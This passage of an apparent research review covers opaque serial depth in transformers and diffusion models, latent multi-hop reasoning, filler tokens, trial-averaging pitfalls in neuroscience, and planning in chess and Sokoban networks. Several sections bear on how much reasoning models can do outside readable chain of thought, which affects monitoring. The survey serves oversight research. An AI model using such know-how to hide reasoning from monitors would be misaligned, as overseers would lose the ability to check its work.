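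A neuron that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies an activation function has a depth of 4. The multiplications happen in parallel and count as one step, the addition takes two steps because the products are added in pairs, and the activation function takes one. With eight inputs the depth would be only 5, because the addition would take one more step.

For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers calculated by hand that the depth is at most 11,322 + 20·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, the bound is 11,662. Each step counted here is a single arithmetic operation, so the figure doesn't mean the model can take 11,662 reasoning steps in the ordinary sense.

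Other designs have different bounds. In a recurrent network that passes a hidden state from token to token, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a model that feeds hidden states back into itself, the bound is the depth of one pass times the number of unread steps. A model that can store activations in permanent memory and process them again later has no bound.

### Which steps count as readable?

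DiffusionGemma, another Google model, shows how much the result depends on this choice. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, each a full forward pass. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position that blends the likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which Google adapted it:

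| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the steps are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the steps are unreadable | 608,016 |

Each additional unread step adds 12,435 operations, since the two DiffusionGemma figures differ by 584,445, which is 47 times 12,435. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which by the same arithmetic gives a depth between 160,000 and 210,000. That is roughly eight to ten times the Gemma 4 figure, instead of nearly 29 times.

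To find out whether people can read the steps, Engels and colleagues restricted the extra vectors to the eight most likely tokens at each position, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most tokens above the 3 percent threshold were the final word at that position, a word that ended up nearby, or something similar in meaning. This supports the lower figure. But someone who can read every intermediate guess may still not know why a guess changed, because any position in the block can influence any other.

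Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rival definition under which DiffusionGemma has high depth. They count an intermediate point as readable only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output there in its original training. Developers must also not have added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. DiffusionGemma's blended vectors do not count as readable under this definition, even if researchers can decode them. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such decoding can fully replace readable text, and expect it to work less well as models grow.

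Their rule has the advantage that developers can apply it before training a model, but it doesn't account for how the text changes later. A model whose written reasoning has degenerated into gibberish still counts as having low depth, because its tokens started out as language.

For a standard transformer with L layers, a residual stream of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues approximate the serial depth between written tokens as L·(4·log₂d + log₂S + 17), rounding the logarithms up. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Running all the layers twice before each token would double the depth. Feeding the hidden state back for 1,000 steps would raise it to about 5 million.

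No open model that writes out its reasoning exceeds 17,000 on their measure. Gemma 4's figure of 21,235 doesn't contradict this, because it uses a different definition and comes from an automatic calculator. For the Gemma 3 models, that calculator's results were about 28 percent higher than the hand calculations.

Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has attracted attention because its chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as that of OpenAI's best earlier models, but it is unclear why Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor.

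All these depths are upper bounds on how much serial reasoning a network could do, and it may do less. A more efficient circuit might do the same computation in fewer operations. A network can also use its layers to refine a guess it already has instead of reasoning further. To find out how many dependent steps a model completes, researchers have to test it on tasks that require them.

### How many steps do models manage?

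Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of all the connections and the name of one end point, and has to name the first point on the path to it without writing anything else. All the paths look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the connections. The researchers trained each model on paths of a single length and gave it feedback only on the final answer.

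A small eight-layer transformer learned to solve puzzles up to three steps deep. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reached five steps after additional training. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, reached seven when the prompt included solved examples. The standard for success was lenient, because a model only had to beat guessing by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of paths.

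Large models trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet some trained on shorter puzzles could handle up to eight steps. When allowed to write out the steps, models learned to solve twenty-step puzzles within 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Saparov and others, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles managed at least 15 steps in one forward pass. The limit on unwritten steps therefore comes mainly from what models learn when training gives feedback only on the final answer. A developer who set out to teach unwritten planning could probably raise it.

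The puzzle measures how far a model can plan, but a model can solve it without weighing alternatives, by starting at the target and working back to the centre. The small transformer seems to have done this when there were three or more paths, because its attention concentrated on the connections between the target and the centre. In versions that failed, attention was spread evenly over all the paths. Xu and colleagues call this consistent with parallel or blind search, but a model that had learned nothing useful could show the same pattern.

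Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested unwritten reasoning with facts that models already know. A two-hop question asks, for instance, which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model must recall the age before it can look up the element. With extra tokens before the answer, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop and 34 percent of three-hop questions right. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but some may have gone unreported.)

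These models have far more than four layers, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain the failure. A comment under the forum post on filler tokens suggests that the order in which the layers store facts may be one reason. To work out when Obama's wife was born, a model has to identify her before it reaches the layers that store her date of birth. If those layers come first, it identifies her too late to use them. Written reasoning avoids this problem because the model processes the written name through all its layers again.

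Difficulty recalling facts also affects accuracy. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75 percent of the four-hop questions.

Greenblatt also asked models to add up several facts that they can recall independently of one another, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died and the number of crusades. Models did better at adding a given number of facts than at chaining the same number of hops, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

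### Filler tokens add width

Filler tokens are tokens with no content of their own, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer. Each one gives the network another position to compute at, but no additional layers. By the formula for Gemma 3 27B, adding 1,024 dots to a prompt of 1,024 tokens raises the upper bound on depth only from 11,522 to 11,542. Testing a model with and without filler is therefore close to an experiment that changes width and holds depth fixed.

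In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a four-layer transformer a list of two-digit codes, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27. It had to say whether the list contained three codes whose first digits sum to a multiple of ten and whose second digits do too, as with 10, 73 and 27. The transformer failed at this task unless it was given dots before the answer, in which case it learned to do it perfectly. In the method the researchers wanted it to learn, the network adds one pair of codes at each dot, then checks in the next layer whether a third code completes the sum. Twelve codes form 66 pairs, and the network can check them all in the same layers.

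The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that followed this parallel method. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results did not help. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that filler tokens can increase what a transformer can compute. In their construction, each filler token stands for one gate or wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers carry out one layer of that circuit. More tokens therefore allow a wider circuit but not a deeper one. For any number of layers, there are problems that a transformer of that depth can't solve even with a large supply of filler, but that some deeper transformer can. The proof does not show that a model would learn the necessary weights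 in training.

Newer models can benefit from filler without special training. In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17 to 31 percent on two-hop questions but only from 5 to 7 percent on three-hop questions.

A reply to the forum post explains that width can help even with questions whose steps must run in order, because it can reduce the number of layers each step needs. Suppose a model has 40 layers and a question needs three lookups of 15 layers each. Those take 45 layers, so they don't fit. If the model can spread part of each lookup over filler positions and finish it in 12 layers, all three fit into 36.

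### Do all models benefit?

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, and the results were mixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them, without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100:

| Model | Arithmetic with several steps | Multiplying four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
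| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

The largest gain, 30 percentage points in arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.6, is less reliable because the researchers could not insert the filler into the model's answer themselves. They warn that this may have affected which answers they counted.

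The effect also depended on the kind of filler and the rest of the prompt. On multiplication problems, the fillers that hurt Qwen3-235B most with no solved examples in the prompt helped it most with five or ten. Lists of animals or colours reduced the larger Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy almost to zero, because the model stopped giving short answers.

Some gains from filler tokens can't come from extra work on the question. Filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Those positions had no access to the numbers, so they could not have helped multiply them. The researchers suggest that the filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention.

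### What the filler positions contain

In other cases, models clearly use the filler positions to work on the question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised accuracy on systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent for Kimi K2. The gains were smaller on sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. DeepSeek V3 improved from 21 to 24 percent and Kimi K2 from 27 to 36 percent.

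The logit lens showed the first of the two facts most strongly at early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both facts usually still appeared but the sum did not.

To test whether the model used these contents, the researchers copied the activations at the filler positions from one question into another that differed in one fact. The answer that matched the copied fact rose from 88th to 18th place in the model's ranking. Copying only the 12 positions where that fact was readable produced 93 percent of this rise, and copying the other 41 had little effect.

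When researchers supply the filler, the network processes all the filler positions in parallel, one layer at a time. A fact at a later position may have emerged in the same layers as a fact at an earlier one, so the order of the positions doesn't show that the model looked up tungsten before carbon. To find the order of the lookups, we would have to compare the layers where each begins and ends.

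The systems of equations involved steps that did depend on one another. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. These patterns fit the theory that filler adds width but not depth, although Brauer and colleagues compared them only by eye and on a single task.

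### More width doesn't imply a comparison

If filler positions attend to the question and the answer depends on what they compute, a gain in accuracy is good evidence of parallel computation, because the number of layers is fixed and the extra work must happen in the same layers as other work. But this work need not involve comparing alternatives. A model might retrieve the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon in parallel because the answer requires both. Filler positions might also repeat the same calculation and make its result more reliable.

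Pfau and colleagues' task comes closer, because the intended method checks many candidate pairs at once and rejects most of them. However, the researchers taught a small model this method, and the model only had to report whether a match existed, not judge which of several options would turn out best.

Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B further with filler, rewarding correct answers. Afterwards, the model was more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right, but a single attempt was hardly more accurate. They speculate that the filler allows internal search, in which the model explores several candidate answers within one forward pass, but say they have no direct evidence for this. The same result could arise if the model considered only one candidate in each attempt but varied it between attempts.

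They suggest drawing many answers from a single stored set of filler activations. If the answers varied, those activations would not determine a single answer. But the variation could reflect only uncertainty, as a spread of probabilities over the next word can, without the model having assessed each candidate separately.

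## Can averaging make serial switching look parallel?

Neuroscientists can record activity inside a brain while it makes a choice, but they still run into mimicry because they usually average their recordings over many trials. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, at irregular intervals. At 20 spikes a second, it fires only about once every 50 milliseconds, which is too little to show how its activity is changing, so researchers combine many repeats of the same trial. The average can show a pattern that never occurred on any of them.

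Suppose two neural systems each have one signal for alternative A and another for alternative B, and each signal ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (full strength). The first system processes only A on half the trials and only B on the rest. The second processes both at half strength on every trial. Each signal averages 0.5 in both systems, however many trials the researcher collects.

Single trials can separate the two. In the switching system, the A signal is always close to 0 or 1, so its distribution has two peaks. The signals are also negatively correlated, because B is low whenever A is high. The table shows what a researcher would find if each signal also contained independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it adds two systems that are harder to classify:

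| System | Average of each signal | Typical values on single trials | Correlation between signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A or only B on each trial | 0.5 | Near 0 or near 1 | −0.86 |
| Both at half strength | 0.5 | Near 0.5 | 0 |
| Both at once, in varying proportions | 0.5 | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | −0.68 |
| Rapid alternation within each trial | 0.5 | Near 0.5 | 0 |

In the system with varying proportions, A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and B gets the rest. Parallel processes that compete for a limited resource in this way are also negatively correlated, so a negative correlation doesn't prove switching. Two peaks in the distribution are better evidence, but noise can hide them. With a noise standard deviation of 0.6, the switching system's two peaks would merge into one, although the correlation would still be −0.41. Each value covers a whole trial, so rapid alternation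 looks like sharing, and only shorter time windows could reveal it.

### Steps that average into a ramp

Neuroscientists have argued for years about how neurons behave on single trials in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the monkey brain involved in planning eye movements. In the usual task, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks at one of two targets to report their overall direction. On average, a neuron that responds to one target speeds up its firing before the monkey chooses that target and slows down before the monkey chooses the other. Many researchers took these gradual changes to be evidence building up towards a decision.

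Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, pointed out that sudden jumps could average into the same ramp. Suppose a neuron jumps from 20 to 40 spikes a second at a random moment between 200 and 700 milliseconds. Its average rate then climbs in a straight line and passes 30 at 450 milliseconds, although the neuron never fires at that rate on any trial. The researchers fitted a jumping model and a gradual model to the single-trial spikes of 40 neurons, and the jumping model did better for 31 of them. (Their question was how one decision develops, not whether the brain weighs two alternatives at once, but the averaging problem is the same.)

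Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) replied in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, citing experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. The neurons changed their firing rate by a graded amount with each shape instead of jumping once. They also called the model comparison unfair, because the jump could happen at any time while the gradual process had to start at the same time on every trial. Latimer and colleagues answered in *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* that the critics were attacking extrapolations the original report had not made.

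In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) found that when the evidence strongly favoured the other target, the gradual model predicted almost no spikes late in the trial, whereas the real neurons kept firing at about 10 spikes a second. They simulated data from the gradual model, and the model comparison correctly identified all but one of the data sets. After they added a constant 10 spikes a second to the simulated rates, the comparison strongly favoured jumps, even though every simulated trial was gradual. Single-trial analysis can therefore give the wrong answer if one of the competing models is a poor version of the idea it represents.

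Latimer and colleagues had themselves said that researchers would need to record many neurons at once. If different neurons jump at different moments of the same trial, their combined activity still rises gradually, so averaging over neurons can mislead just as averaging over trials can. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains that recording many neurons at once was difficult because neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are scattered through this area.

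In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used new probes to record up to 203 neurons there at once and combined their activity into a single signal. On individual trials the signal wandered up and down, and the trials spread apart over time much as random walks would. Averaged over trials, the signal formed the familiar ramp. It also helped predict which target the monkey would choose and how soon. This is good evidence that the population accumulates evidence gradually, though single neurons could still jump at different moments.

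Abrupt changes do occur in other brain regions. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, had rats listen to clicks from the left and right and turn to the side with more clicks. They used recordings from the frontal cortex and striatum to estimate when the rat made up its mind. They could find this moment on about 35 percent of trials, and its timing varied widely. When they lined up the trials by this moment, clicks heard before it influenced the choice, but the influence of later clicks dropped abruptly to zero. When they lined up the trials by the start of the sound, the abrupt drop became a smooth curve.

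Averages can also suggest differences that don't exist. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) studied monkeys judging the main colour of a checkerboard. When averaged over trials, some neurons' firing rates ramped and others followed quite different patterns. But on single trials, most of the neurons followed the same kind of process and differed mainly in how their firing rates depended on its state.

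### Neurons that switch between two sounds

An experiment with sounds comes closer to the question of serial and parallel processing. In *Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018) trained two monkeys to look towards each sound they heard. Some trials had one sound, and others had two at once, 30 degrees apart. The researchers recorded 166 neurons in the inferior colliculus, an early stage of the auditory pathway where firing rates indicate a sound's location.

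When trials were pooled, the neurons' response to two sounds usually looked like the average of their responses to each sound alone. But the monkeys located both sounds correctly on roughly three-quarters of trials. If the neurons had really fired at that average rate, the monkeys should have heard a single sound halfway between the two.

Caruso and colleagues therefore looked at the spread of spike counts. Suppose a neuron fires 40 spikes on average for sound A and 20 for sound B, with the random variation typical of neurons. If it averages the two sounds, its counts on two-sound trials have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. If it responds to A on half of those trials and to B on the other half, the mean is still 30, but the standard deviation is about 11.4.

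The researchers compared each neuron's responses to two sounds together with its responses to each sound alone. They could classify 72 of these comparisons with high confidence. In 50, the neuron responded on some trials as it did to one sound alone and on other trials as it did to the other. In 18, its spike counts fell between those for the two sounds alone, which could mean either true averaging or switching within a trial. A finer analysis of those 18 found five that fluctuated within trials and four that stayed steady near the average, while most of the others were unclear. Because the analysis used 50-millisecond windows, faster switching would have looked like averaging, so some of the steady cases may also have been switching.

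*Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* (2016) reports a similar result for an area that processes visual motion. The neurons seemed to average their responses to the stimuli when trials were pooled, but analysis of single trials favoured switching.

Even if single neurons switch between sounds, the whole system may not be serial, because a population represents both sounds at once when one neuron responds to sound A while its neighbour responds to sound B. *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway* (2024) describes this as a way for the brain to keep track of several objects simultaneously. To find out whether the whole population switches, researchers have to check whether its neurons switch together. Caruso and colleagues did this for 34 pairs of neurons and found that when one neuron's response was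 more A-like, the other's tended to be too. In one monkey, the neurons' activity also predicted which sound it would look at first. Both results suggest some coordination, but they do not show that the whole population represents only one sound at a time.

### Alternating between options

In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Rich and Wallis (2016) studied a brain region involved in judging how valuable an option is. They found that its activity alternated rapidly between representing the values of the available options, in patterns that predicted the choice. Averaging over trials would blur this alternation because the switches can happen at different times in different trials.

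Eye movements may drive some of this switching. In *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* (2024), two monkeys saw two risky offers one after the other on opposite sides of a screen. After the offers disappeared, the monkeys kept looking at the empty spots where the offers had been. Orbitofrontal activity reflected the value of the offer that had appeared where the monkey was looking, and the longer the monkey looked there, the more likely it was to choose that offer.

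In the rat hippocampus, alternation can be so fast that even a one-second average of a single trial would hide it. Many neurons there fire when the animal is at a particular place, but they can also represent places it has yet to reach. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a 2022 review, describes a 2020 study by Kay and colleagues in which activity represented alternative locations ahead of a moving rat. The location represented could change with each cycle of the theta rhythm, about every 125 milliseconds, and keep alternating over many cycles. If four of the eight cycles in a second represent the left path and four the right, the average over that second shows both paths at half strength. According to *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021), the prefrontal cortex also separates future paths into alternating cycles.

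These recordings show that the rat's brain represents both paths, but not that it evaluates them. The orbitofrontal results are stronger evidence of evaluation because they concern the options' values and predict the choice.

Alternation also has features of both serial and parallel processing. Only one option is active at any moment, as in a serial system. But work on one begins before work on the other has ended, so the two evaluations overlap over the whole decision, as in a parallel system. A researcher who calls processing serial or parallel therefore has to say which time scale they mean.

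### Taking in evidence together and using it in turn

A system can also be parallel at one stage and serial at the next. In *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition*, Kang, Löffler and colleagues (2021) tested this in people using only behavioural data. Participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was mostly blue or yellow and whether it was moving left or right. They gave both answers with a single movement to one of four targets.

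A harder colour judgement increased response time by about the same amount, however difficult the motion judgement was. A serial system that completes both processes would produce this additive pattern. A serial model also fitted better than a parallel one for nine of the eleven participants.

The researchers then showed the dots for only 120 milliseconds. They expected accuracy to suffer, since a serial system would have to divide this short time between colour and motion. But the three participants were as accurate when judging both as when judging either alone, and took only 100 to 200 milliseconds longer to respond. Kang and colleagues concluded that people take in both kinds of evidence at once, hold it briefly in a buffer and then add it to one decision at a time. Results from longer displays supported this. At intermediate durations, two participants judged colour less accurately when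 the motion was difficult, and the best-fitting model had a buffer that held about 80 milliseconds of evidence.

In another experiment, people reported colour with one hand and motion with the other, each as soon as they had decided. The first response came later when the other decision was hard. This should not happen if people finish one decision before starting the other, so they seemed to switch back and forth. For seven of the eight participants, the fitted model switched about every 700 milliseconds on average.

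Kang and colleagues rejected a parallel model in which neither decision slows the other down. Their results don't rule out a parallel system with a fixed total capacity, which can mimic a serial one. Recordings from inside the brain could help tell the two systems apart, but not if researchers averaged them over trials. A serial system switches between decisions at different times from trial to trial, so the average would show both decisions building up together.

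### Pooling the runs of a network

A transformer has no random spikes to average out, but researchers often average its results for other reasons. They average over prompts to get a general result, over answer orders to cancel a preference for the option listed first, and over networks trained from different random seeds to show that a finding doesn't depend on one seed. Each kind of averaging can make serial processing look parallel.

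Suppose a language model has to choose between plans X and Y. It evaluates whichever plan comes first in the prompt in layers 10 to 17, and the other in layers 18 to 25. A researcher has a probe for each plan that gives 1 while the model is evaluating it and 0 otherwise. If the researcher presents the plans in both orders and averages the results, they look like this:

| Probe | Layers 10–17 | Layers 18–25 |
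|---|---|---|
| X, when X comes first | 1 | 0 |
| X, when Y comes first | 0 | 1 |
| X, averaged over both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y, averaged over both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the averages, the model appears to evaluate both plans at half strength through sixteen layers, which it never does. Averaging over random seeds could mislead in the same way if some of the trained networks started with X and others with Y. A model might also consider only "rabbit" for some couplets and only "habit" for others, and averaging over those prompts would make it look as if it always considers both.

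Researchers therefore have to analyse each run separately before summarising across runs. In each run, they can find the layers where each evaluation begins and ends, or check whether one signal is low when the other is high. This applies both to averaged belief curves from looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, and to factorial tests on activations.

Even in a single run, both probes may give 0.5 because they don't detect which plan the model is evaluating. To check this, the researcher can run the model with only plan X and then with only plan Y, much like Caruso and colleagues' trials with one sound. If the probes give clear readings in those runs but intermediate values when both plans are present, sharing becomes more plausible, though the second plan may also have made the activations harder to read.

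Examining a single component of a network can be misleading, just as examining a single neuron can. In a given run, one attention head may process only plan X while another head in the same layer processes only plan Y. Each head would look selective on its own, although the network is processing both plans in parallel.

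## Do networks that plan ahead consider several plans at once?

A network can plan ahead without comparing plans. A chess network might follow one line of play to its end and then play the first move of that line, and a language model might pick one rhyme word and write towards it. To show that a network compares plans in parallel, a researcher needs evidence that it represents at least two plans, evaluates each of them, does so in overlapping layers or steps, and uses the results to choose between them. Researchers have found good evidence of planning in networks that play chess and Sokoban and in some language models, but few experiments have looked for a second plan.

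### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out moves on a virtual board. The researchers studied only the network that proposes moves, without the search program, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single forward pass. This network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers guessed that it would store information about a future move at the square where the piece lands.

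Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook makes the third move. If Leela looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect its decision to put the knight on g6.

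To test this with activation patching, the researchers slightly altered each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They kept only alterations that changed Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network, since a simple rule of thumb would probably miss such a difference. They then copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, they patched the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This cut the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

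One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting just the weight between these two squares to zero cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting all the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

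Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the square where that piece would land. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. This suggests that Leela works out what the piece could do from its new square, which would be part of evaluating the plan. A probe also predicted where the third move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

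All this is strong evidence that Leela plans, but the researchers chose puzzles with a single winning line and looked only for traces of that line. They say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines. It might find one promising line through pattern recognition, check that it works, and never consider another.

### Two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to longer lines and to positions with two good moves. In the longer lines, Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes predicted it only slightly better than probes on a random network did, and patching its square had a small effect.

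The experiment on two good moves comes closest to testing for a comparison. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and predicted with high confidence how play would continue after either. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares so that patching could separate their effects. Of about 4 million puzzles, about 600 met these conditions. The results come from four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

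Patching the square where the first move of one line (B) lands raised the odds of the first move of the other line (A), and vice versa. This is unsurprising, since interfering with one option should help the other. But patching the landing square of B's *third* move also often raised the odds of A's first move. Leela's choice between the two first moves therefore seems to depend on what would happen later in both lines.

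Part of this effect arises because the network's move probabilities must sum to 100 percent. Suppose Leela gives A 45 percent, B 45 percent and all other moves 10 percent. If patching halves the weight on B and changes nothing else, the probabilities become about 58, 29 and 13 percent. A gains 13 points although Leela's assessment of it hasn't changed. This is still a comparison, but a very simple one, in which the network scores each line separately and the output layer picks the higher score.

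Coactive processing, in which neither line is assessed separately, could produce the same result. The raw scores that Leela converts into probabilities could help distinguish these accounts. If damaging B's third move lowers only B's raw score, the network has probably kept the two assessments separate until the end. If A's raw score also rises, information about the two lines has mixed earlier. Cruz reports changes in log odds, which can't distinguish the two cases because they depend on all the scores.

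Some evidence also suggests that Leela processes the two lines partly in the same layer. When both lines have the pattern that the head in layer 12 responds to, the head appears to carry information from the third move back to the first in each line, without mixing the lines. If it does this for both lines in the same forward pass, at least one step of each evaluation happens in that layer. The head also does this for the best line in puzzles where Leela chooses a different move, so the network can process a line that it doesn't play.

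However, Cruz's patching results are averages over puzzles, so Leela may have traced only line A in some puzzles and only line B in others. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that both third moves affect the choice in the same puzzle. Cruz also says that the experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. Even so, the experiments are the best evidence so far that a chess network considers two plans in one pass.

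### Finding the right move and playing another

Look-ahead doesn't always decide what Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to show which move Leela ranked highest at each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final layer.

Leela still seems to look ahead in these positions, so a failure to do so probably doesn't explain its mistakes. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues and got similar results. The third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, and the head in layer 12 still carried information back from it. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles that Leela solves.

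Sandmann and colleagues instead attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. In 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, and in 68 percent Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The later layers also gave more weight to moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers shifted the activations at layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in a more general set of 10,000, but failed 129 it had solved before. The preference for safety is therefore useful even in some puzzles.

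Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. If Leela had picked its move by comparing these two ratings, it would nearly always have picked the right one.

Sandmann and colleagues tested for look-ahead along the correct line, but not along the line that starts with Leela's quiet move. Leela may have looked ahead from the quiet move and evaluated it wrongly. Or it may have looked ahead along only one line and then added a bonus for any move that looks safe. In that case, the network represents two alternatives but evaluates only one of them by its consequences.

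The layer-by-layer readings could also make parallel search look serial. In one puzzle, Leela's top-ranked move was a queen move at the input, then a capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9, a rook move at layer 12 and finally the correct knight sacrifice. Leela may have considered these moves one after another, but it could also have been evaluating them all throughout, with the knight sacrifice overtaking the others late because its benefits take the most steps to work out.

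### Revising a plan in Sokoban

In recurrent networks, researchers can watch a plan change from one step to the next. Sandmann and colleagues cite two groups who did this with networks that had learned to play Sokoban through trial and error. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

The first group, Bush, Chung and colleagues, used probes to read which way the network would later push a box from each square. Together, these readings mapped the planned routes, and changing the corresponding activations could make the network follow a different route. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares at the same time, which Bush and colleagues compare to a parallel search from both ends.

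Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to the network's weights. Certain channels in the network's memory each represent pushes in one direction, and the connections between these channels extend a route step by step. When a route runs into an obstacle, the network writes negative values into the channels. The negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can grow in their place.

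The network clearly does much of this work in parallel, but it can build several routes at once without comparing alternatives. In a level with four boxes, for example, a single plan includes four routes, one for each box. The network would be comparing alternatives if two routes for the *same* box were active together and it kept the better one. Erasing a blocked route and growing another is closer to serial search, because the second route forms after the first has failed.

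### Planning a rhyme

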